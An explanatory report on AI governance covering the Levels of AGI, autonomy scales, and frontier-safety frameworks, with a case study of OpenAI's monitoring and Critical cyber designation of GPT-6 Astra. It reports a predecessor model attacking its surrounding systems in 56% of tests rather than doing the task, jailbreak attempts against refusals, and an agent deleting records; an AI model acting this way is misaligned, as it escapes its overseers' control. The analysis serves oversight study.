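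This is good evidence that something affected junior staff in particular, but not that AI caused all of it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many employers had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both could lead firms to stop recruiting beginners while keeping experienced staff. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the overall mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of computing. The two findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market. The cause affects which remedy a government should choose. Lower interest rates might restore ordinary hiring, but they would not teach graduates the skills they used to learn in junior jobs that AI now does.

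Laws on AI are in force in all three of the largest markets, though they cover different things:

| Place | In force by December 2026 | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bans on some uses, such as social scoring (since February 2025), and duties for developers of general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Main duties for high-risk systems: December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
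| California | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (since January 2026) | |
| New York | | Similar duties for large developers under the RAISE Act: January 2027 |
| China | Rules for public generative AI services (since August 2023) and labels on AI-generated content (since September 2025) | |

The EU's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The EU postponed these rules partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. An employer could therefore read the requirements in 2024 and still have no agreed way to prove that its software met them.

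The American state laws mainly give officials information. California's law could alert the state that a model has helped someone attack a computer network, but it does not repair a hospital's scanners. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, reporting helps people identify a risk, but someone still has to choose and pay for a defence. China's labels are closer to a defence because they can warn viewers that a video is artificial, but a fraudster using a downloaded model has a strong reason to leave the label off.

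## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, 2023–2026

The AI laws in force by 2026 apply to systems whether or not they are called AGI, but companies that promise AGI and forecasters who predict its date need to define it. In November 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the single human-level threshold with a grid that classifies systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. They have since revised the paper, most recently in September 2025, but have kept the grid.

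### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues first reviewed nine well-known definitions and tests, from Turing's imitation game to a 2023 claim that AGI had already arrived. They drew six principles from the review:

1. *Capabilities, not processes.* The imitation game often reveals how easy people are to fool. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a program that really has a mind, but scientists have no agreed test for that. Gubrud compared AGI with the brain, yet language models succeed without learning as people do. An AGI therefore need not be conscious or think like a human.
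2. *Generality and performance.* Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they handled so many subjects and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if a model's code and mathematics are unreliable.
3. *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.* Legg and Goertzel's definition covers the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Murray Shanahan and Gary Marcus put more weight on learning and flexibility, so the principle adds metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills would make a system more general, but most definitions do not require them.
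4. *Potential, not deployment.* OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, and a system produces economic value only when someone uses it. A legal ban could then stop a capable system from counting as AGI.
5. *Ecological validity*, which means testing tasks that people value in real life. Mustafa Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the complexity of this test but worry that rewarding profit alone could encourage harmful behaviour.
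6. *A path, not a single endpoint.* With several levels, people can attach different tests, risks and ways of working to each.

The fourth principle is the hardest to defend, because evaluators can observe only performance under particular conditions, not potential itself. This problem had already complicated the rating of DALL-E 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the same model can behave very differently depending on its tools and environment.

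Suppose an AI tax adviser outperforms 90% of accountants on a thousand tidy test cases but only matches the median accountant with real clients, who forget to mention a second home, upload blurred receipts and ask the wrong question. The principle of potential seems to support rating the adviser on the test cases. But the principle of ecological validity supports rating it on its work with real clients, and Morris and colleagues want tests that measure deployed performance instead of idealised performance.

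A realistic trial can partly reconcile the two. The company could let 200 real clients use the adviser and have an accountant check each return before filing it. That would test the system on real cases without requiring a licence or mass sales, so it is consistent with the fourth principle if "deployment" means official approval and widespread use. The trial would still miss abilities that take years to show, such as advising a family business until the owner retires.

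### The grid

The percentiles below refer to adults who have the relevant skill. The example systems are the ones that Morris and colleagues chose in 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people to do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
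| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models for short essays and simple code | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions) | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

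To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it can do better on some.

The grid makes some disagreements about AGI easier to resolve. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging (level 1), those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. In 2023, Norvig could therefore have called ChatGPT AGI and Legg could have disagreed, even if both placed it at level 1 and differed only on which level to call AGI.

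Percentiles, however, rank people without measuring how far apart they are in skill. Most trained typists copy a page with very few errors, so removing one error per page might lift a program from Competent to Exceptional. In mathematics, the difference between the 90th and the 99th percentile could be years of study. A move from level 3 to level 4 therefore represents very different amounts of progress in different fields. At level 5, comparison with skilled adults may be impossible, since Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might communicate with animals, which none of them can do.

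The grid is also much finer for performance than for generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as either present or absent. They propose five levels based on how many tasks and kinds of task a system has mastered. For example, a program might do excellent legal, accounting and medical work but be unable to learn a new skill. It would be much less narrow than a chess program, but it would lack the metacognitive ability that the general column requires. A scale of generality could place it between narrow and general.

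### Ratings after 2023

Morris and colleagues rated language models as Emerging overall because, in September 2023, the models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. The latest version of the paper still gives these ratings, and METR repeats them in a note on definitions of AGI.

These ratings are out of date, since mathematics, one of the two weaknesses behind them, was among GPT-5's strengths by 2025. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a rating of any frontier model of 2026, so anyone who cites the paper to call such a model "Emerging AGI" is applying a judgement about much earlier models.

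Google DeepMind uses "AGI" for more than one level, so its forecasts can't replace a rating. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and said it could arrive within the coming years. That definition seems to match the Competent level. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report*, the company's safety paper from the same month forecast an "Exceptional AGI", at the 99th percentile, before the end of the decade.

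In *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) described the forecast as "human-level AI" that could plausibly arrive by 2030. A reader could easily take this to mean a system as good as a typical skilled adult, which is two levels below the one in the forecast. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said that AGI could be four years away or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). This implies that he did not consider the models of the time to be AGI. It does not show that he would have rated them below Competent, because it is unclear which level he had in mind.

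### How many tasks are "most"?

Suppose testers divide cognitive work into ten families of tasks, such as writing, mathematics and planning. A system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults:

99, 97, 95, 90, 85, 70, 60, 55, 40, 20

If the system has to reach a level on *k* of the ten families, its *k*th-highest score determines its rating:

| Meaning of "most" | Deciding score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
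| Six of ten | 70 | Competent |
| Eight of ten | 55 | Competent |
| Nine of ten | 40 | Emerging |
| All ten | 20 | Emerging |

The last two ratings assume that a skilled adult at the 20th percentile does at least as well as an unskilled person. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means eight of ten, but only an Emerging AGI if it means nine.

Morris and colleagues do not specify the required share, and their hints suggest different answers. In one place they would accept a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark, which this one does. In a footnote they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, and mention 90% as an example without adopting it. They also write that finding several ordinary tasks a system cannot do adequately is enough to show that it has not reached a level, and the two families where this system is weak could easily contain several such tasks.

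The list of tasks matters as much as the required share. If the score of 20 is for memory, the testers might decide to measure short-term and long-term memory separately. If the system scored 20 on both, it would reach the median on eight of eleven families, or 73%. Under an 80% rule, it would fall from Competent to Emerging because the testers had split one family into two.

Morris and colleagues also raise the possibility that some tasks are compulsory, but do not settle it. If the score of 20 is for learning new skills, one could argue that the system does not belong in the general column, however well it does elsewhere.

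The levels also don't specify whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. A program could match the median translator working alone but fall well below the median translator who uses translation software. As more professionals adopt AI, the second standard rises, so a system could lose its rating without getting any worse. Morris and colleagues think the choice may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, for example, they might prefer a comparison with drivers who have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers the car would replace.

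Two later proposals are more definite. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system by its worst result in each family of tasks and sets a threshold for every family, so strong writing cannot make up for weak memory. The system above would fail if every threshold were the 50th percentile. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical requirements for each level. For example, "self-improving AI" must, among other conditions, keep improving in at least one domain for seven consecutive days.

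Fixed numbers let two testers reach the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. The second proposal gives no obvious reason why seven days should count as self-improvement when six do not. A rule based on the worst result also lets one badly designed test heavily affect the outcome. Morris and colleagues had a reasonable motive for leaving such choices open, because they wanted people from several organisations and disciplines to develop the benchmark and keep adding tasks to it.

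Aguilera Briones notes that the scheme has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which sells AI models. Renaming level 4 was harmless, but changing the meaning of "most" could move one of the company's products up a level. Google DeepMind's researchers have since proposed a more detailed framework for measuring cognitive abilities, and Burnell and colleagues describe the Levels as a first step towards it.

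Until people agree on a benchmark, a profile is more informative than a single level. An evaluator could report that the system above reaches Competent on eight of ten families and Expert on four of those, and name the two on which it is weak. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish such a profile for each model.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, by how people and AI divide the work. For each division of work, their table lists the capability that would probably make it practical and examples of the risks it introduces.

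| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability probably needed | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Lost skills, disrupted industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
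| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a weaker sense that humans are exceptional |
| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI | AI with the wrong goals, concentrated power |

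An AI system with little autonomy can still be risky. "Levels of AGI" lists radicalisation as a risk at autonomy level 2 because a recommender system can choose most of what someone watches, even though that person chose to open the app.

Risks also change with capability. Morris and colleagues expect most risks below Expert AGI to come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. An Expert AGI would probably make fewer mistakes but displace more workers. A still more capable system might deceive its operators. Risk also depends on the order in which a system gains skills, since one that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be especially dangerous.

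The top autonomy level, level 5, combines two ideas. "Fully autonomous" describes how a system operates, but Morris and colleagues also assume that such a system acts as people intend and knows when to consult them. Suppose a company lets an unreliable agent manage its files overnight, and the agent deletes the customer records. The agent acted alone, so it would be at level 5 in the first sense but not the second. The first sense is more useful to an accident investigator because it describes how much freedom the company gave the agent.

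Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid this problem by defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Their five levels describe the user's role. They illustrate them with one request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy, and keep the model and its tools the same throughout:

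- *Operator*: the user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked.
- *Collaborator*: the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides the work. The user might analyse the data while the agent reads the reports, and can take over at any time.
- *Consultant*: the agent plans and does most of the work, but asks which topics to explore. The user can comment and request changes but may not be able to take over.
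- *Approver*: the agent involves the user only in decisions with serious consequences.
- *Observer*: the user watches and can do little except shut the agent down in an emergency.

The two scales use the same words for different things. The consultant is the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

They also differ over how closely autonomy depends on capability. Morris and colleagues think that greater capability "unlocks" greater autonomy, though designers need not use it. Feng and colleagues stress that a weak agent can also work alone if its task is simple. An agent that can only use a calculator might process figures all day without supervision, while a far more capable one asks before every step. Both claims are plausible. The calculator agent needs little ability because its task is limited, and it would need far more to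 run an accounts department.

An agent's autonomy in practice can differ from what its developer intended. If an agent meant to work alone gets stuck every ten minutes, its user is a collaborator. Feng and colleagues propose testing autonomy separately from capability, with a user taking part, and having an independent body certify an agent's level. A certificate would be informative only if the tests resembled ordinary use closely enough to show how often the agent gets stuck.

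### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and their colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil go further in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), using one scale for an agent's ability and another for its authority. They compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

| Level | What the agent can do (C1–C5) | What the organisation allows (A1–A5) |
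|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result | Do one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, which people may act on |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit the damage |
| 4 | Complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
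| 5 | Run and adapt an entire operation | Make decisions alone under policies that people set in advance |

Capability sets the upper limit, so an agent at C4 can have at most A4. The organisation then checks whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, lowers the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

Suppose an agent can find and correct errors in a payroll system by itself, which puts it at C4. At A4 it might pay 5,000 people the wrong amount before anyone noticed, so the company rejects that level. At A3 the agent prepares each correction, a manager approves it, and the company can restore yesterday's records. The company accepts this risk and chooses A3. It might let the same agent tidy up meeting notes at A4, because a mistake there would do little harm.

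How easily people can undo an action is especially important. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that changes code under version control, where a programmer can restore the old code, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant, where an operator may not be able to undo a reaction. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

Morris and colleagues had already distinguished ability from permission in 2023. Zheng and colleagues add a procedure for companies to follow, but it relies on each company's own risk assessment, so another company might give the same agent more freedom. Their only example, a data-engineering agent, shows that the procedure can be used but not that it prevents accidents. A permitted level restrains an agent only if someone enforces it. Withholding access to the payment system would stop the payroll agent from making payments even if it ignored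 an instruction to wait for approval.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would be as useful for AGI as the levels of driving automation had been for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, the driver does everything. Level 1 provides one form of assistance, and Level 2 combines several while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. A Level 4 car needs no driver under certain conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

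The SAE scale gave engineers and regulators a common way to describe who was driving. Tesla's Autopilot, despite its name, is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. Since 2021 the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 and above, and the scale saved it from having to invent its own categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the scale for AI agents because they think regulators need similar distinctions to avoid applying the same rules to a simple automated workflow and a system that acts independently.

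The comparison with the SAE levels of driving automation works much better for autonomy than for performance. The SAE levels divide the work between driver and car without rating how well the car drives, so a clumsy robotaxi that needs no driver within one district is at Level 4, above an excellent motorway assistant that needs supervision, which is at Level 2. DeepMind's performance levels rank a system's skill against people's. Morris and colleagues suggest that a Level 5 car would probably also be a level 5 narrow AI, but the matching numbers are a coincidence, because a car could drive everywhere without help and still drive worse than a careful person.

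The shared numbering has spread to other schemes, which makes "Level 5 AI" even more ambiguous unless the speaker names the scale. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) draws on both the driving levels and the Levels of AGI for a five-stage roadmap for robots. Its top level is an all-purpose robot that meets a wide range of daily needs, and the paper compares this level to a still-emerging stage of AGI in text. OpenAI's five stages use similar numbers for different kinds of work.

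Driving is also one task, in conditions that engineers can specify. The same is true of a payroll agent but not of a general-purpose model, which is also why such a model has no single technology readiness level. Zheng and colleagues add that scales modelled on driving often combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. Regulators have to separate the two even for cars, because a robotaxi that can drive itself through a city may still lack permission to carry passengers there.

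Numbered levels can also wrongly suggest that developers should move up one level at a time, and that risk rises steadily as they do. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, tested a motorway system that needed a person ready to take over. Some of the employees testing it stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep, so the company gave up on that approach and worked on cars that need no driver. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions could also stop paying attention. After 200 sensible requests in a row, a payroll manager may approve the next one without reading it.

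## Danger thresholds and the safeguards they require, 2023–2026

In 2023, AI companies began to publish thresholds that classify models by the harm they could cause or help people cause. Each threshold requires action, such as restricting access or stopping development. Google DeepMind's performance levels, by contrast, compare a model with skilled adults and don't require anyone to act when a model moves up a level. A model could be mediocre at most office work and still cross a harm threshold because it is very good at breaking into computer networks.

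The schemes concern extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An AI tool that helped fraudsters steal $5 billion a year would do too little damage to be covered, so OpenAI would have to deal with it under its other rules.

### From a named capability to a decision

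OpenAI's procedure has five main steps:

1. *Name a capability.* OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.
2. *Set the levels.* A *High* capability significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A *Critical* capability creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
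3. *Test the model.* Testers use a version that almost never refuses requests, together with the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a level.
4. *Decide what the results mean.* The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for further evidence.
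5. *Apply safeguards or hold the model back.* A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The committee makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The tests are often inconclusive. Suppose testers ask 40 people with basic laboratory training to do a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. Of the 20 who use only the internet, 4 succeed, compared with 9 of the 20 who also use the model. The success rate rises from 20% to 45%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +53 percentage points, so the model might more than triple a novice's chances or not help at all.

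Failing a test is also weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing it. A model that writes a working *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) clearly has that ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with better tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Four ways of handling doubt

Anthropic modelled its *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, ASL-1 systems, such as chess programs, posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little more practical help than a search engine. ASL-3 models substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Each level had its own safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis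 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, is organised around arguments for a model's safety rather than around ASLs. For each dangerous capability, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy still uses the name ASL-3 for a set of protections, including programs that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.

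Two of the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for both. For the higher threshold, it recommends that developers also be able to keep out well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

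Another threshold concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic would consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research probably helped to double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally triple both their computing and the efficiency of their methods each year, effective computing grows ninefold a year. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

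Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds* below these levels so it can prepare before a later model reaches them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cyberattack levels but not the level itself, and the company sped up its work on safeguards.

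The EU's AI Act starts from computing instead of a test of capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. For most language models, engineers estimate this as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data would take 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, though the two models would probably be about equally capable. The developer of the larger model would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious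 incidents.

| Scheme | What triggers the duty | What happens when the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A dangerous capability, or heavy reliance on AI that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Anthropic assesses the risk in a public report. It recommends that developers argue for safety against sabotage even when the risk is merely plausible |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | A High or Critical capability | OpenAI starts work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross the threshold, and can order more tests |
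| Google DeepMind's framework | A Critical Capability Level | The company prepares safeguards once a model reaches the alert threshold |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | The developer has to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold is an exception |

Only the EU's rule sets out in advance who has to prove what, while the companies decide for themselves how much doubt is enough to act on. But the EU's threshold does not show whether regulators should worry about hacking or disease, and it may miss a small model with one dangerous skill unless the Commission designates that model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with such laws, uses legal computing thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

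### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to act on inconclusive evidence in August 2026, while it was developing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown security flaws and develop working exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
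- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Without waiting for a firm conclusion, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent. It also paused some training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

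OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A fast program can do a lot of damage in an hour, as Knight Capital's trading software did in 2012. For the released version of Astra, OpenAI planned monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically.

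By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

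This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't match the first condition exactly. The condition refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and an operating system. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's summary uses the less demanding phrase "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI could still reasonably designate Astra, since its framework calls for an overall judgement, and waiting for successful attacks on many more systems would have delayed the safeguards.

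The safeguards had to deal with both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its restrictions, a large improvement on Sol's 59%, but OpenAI still could not rely on refusals alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and takes extra precautions with high-risk accounts.

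OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very difficult task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but even a model that made no attempts in 100 tests could have a true rate of up to about 3%.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, planning to give more defenders access later. Ordinary users got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. For example, a programmer who left an agent running overnight might find that it had stopped after an hour.

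It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to its own framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 the update was still under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before the designation. *Path to Astra* describes what the safeguards must achieve, which may count as specifying them, but does not mention a revised framework. OpenAI was therefore developing the model while still revising the framework that applied to it.

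A model's ability to help make chemical or biological weapons is harder to test than its ability to hack. OpenAI could let Astra attack a browser in a closed environment and see whether the attack worked. Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make and release a pathogen, so Anthropic has to infer the danger from safer tasks. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also requires a comparison with what a team could have done with only the AI models of 2023, which has to be estimated.

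In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also acted before it was certain, but it could test Astra's attacks directly and went from being unsure to making a designation in 25 days.

### Who sets and applies the thresholds

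AI companies choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests, interpret the results and can rewrite the rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this quickly, but it also lets a company relax a rule just before the rule becomes hard to comply with.

A company can remove a danger from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained in the framework that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, that many solutions had to come from society as a whole, and that its usage rules still covered political manipulation. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.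 Both companies could defend their decisions, but the same capability now triggered a formal duty only at Google DeepMind.

A vaguely worded duty can also leave a company a lot of freedom. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document is not much of a commitment. In the Astra case, for example, an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether refusing 91.5% of those requests is enough or whether OpenAI should have aimed for 99%.

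OpenAI also dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025, since they did not affect its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, argues that these levels had helped people compare models. The loss is limited, because a Medium rating did not prevent a release, but outsiders now have less warning that a model is approaching High.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is more serious. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The 2026 policy no longer includes this unilateral promise. Anthropic now promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued,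 the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's argument is plausible, because a pause by one company does little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model the next month. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. A pledge to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons to continue, and competition is the most likely reason. The policy also added public Risk Reports and goals against which Anthropic grades itself. These make its decisions easier to criticise, but criticism does not oblige Anthropic to stop training a model.

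OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since 2025. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. Before doing so, it must confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are useful, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

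In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, telling reporters that it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story to say the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

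The accounts agree that different people were responsible for different risks, but disagree on whether those people still formed one team. Putting risk specialists next to the engineers could help them notice problems earlier, as TNW points out, but it could also leave nobody with an overview. TNW overstates the old team's role when it says the team "owned" the decision on whether a model was Critical. Under the written framework, the Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. OpenAI also made the costly Astra designation a month after the reported change. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the process had stopped working, but under either account the people who judged the danger worked for the company that wanted to sell the model.

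### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor could repeat a company's tests, check whether the results support its conclusions, or check whether it kept its promises. In Astra's case, an auditor might have asked how many systems count as "many" and whether development should have stopped until OpenAI updated its framework. Existing arrangements leave much of this to the companies. OpenAI promises independent tests if it considers them warranted and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic plans to have at least one qualified and disinterested outsider review its reports on highly capable models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter and normally calls for developers of models with systemic risk to use independent evaluators, though it allows exceptions.

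An audit just before release may also come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. An auditor who arrives a week before release can read the records of the research phase but cannot observe it. This matters for a Critical model, which could do harm inside the company before its release.

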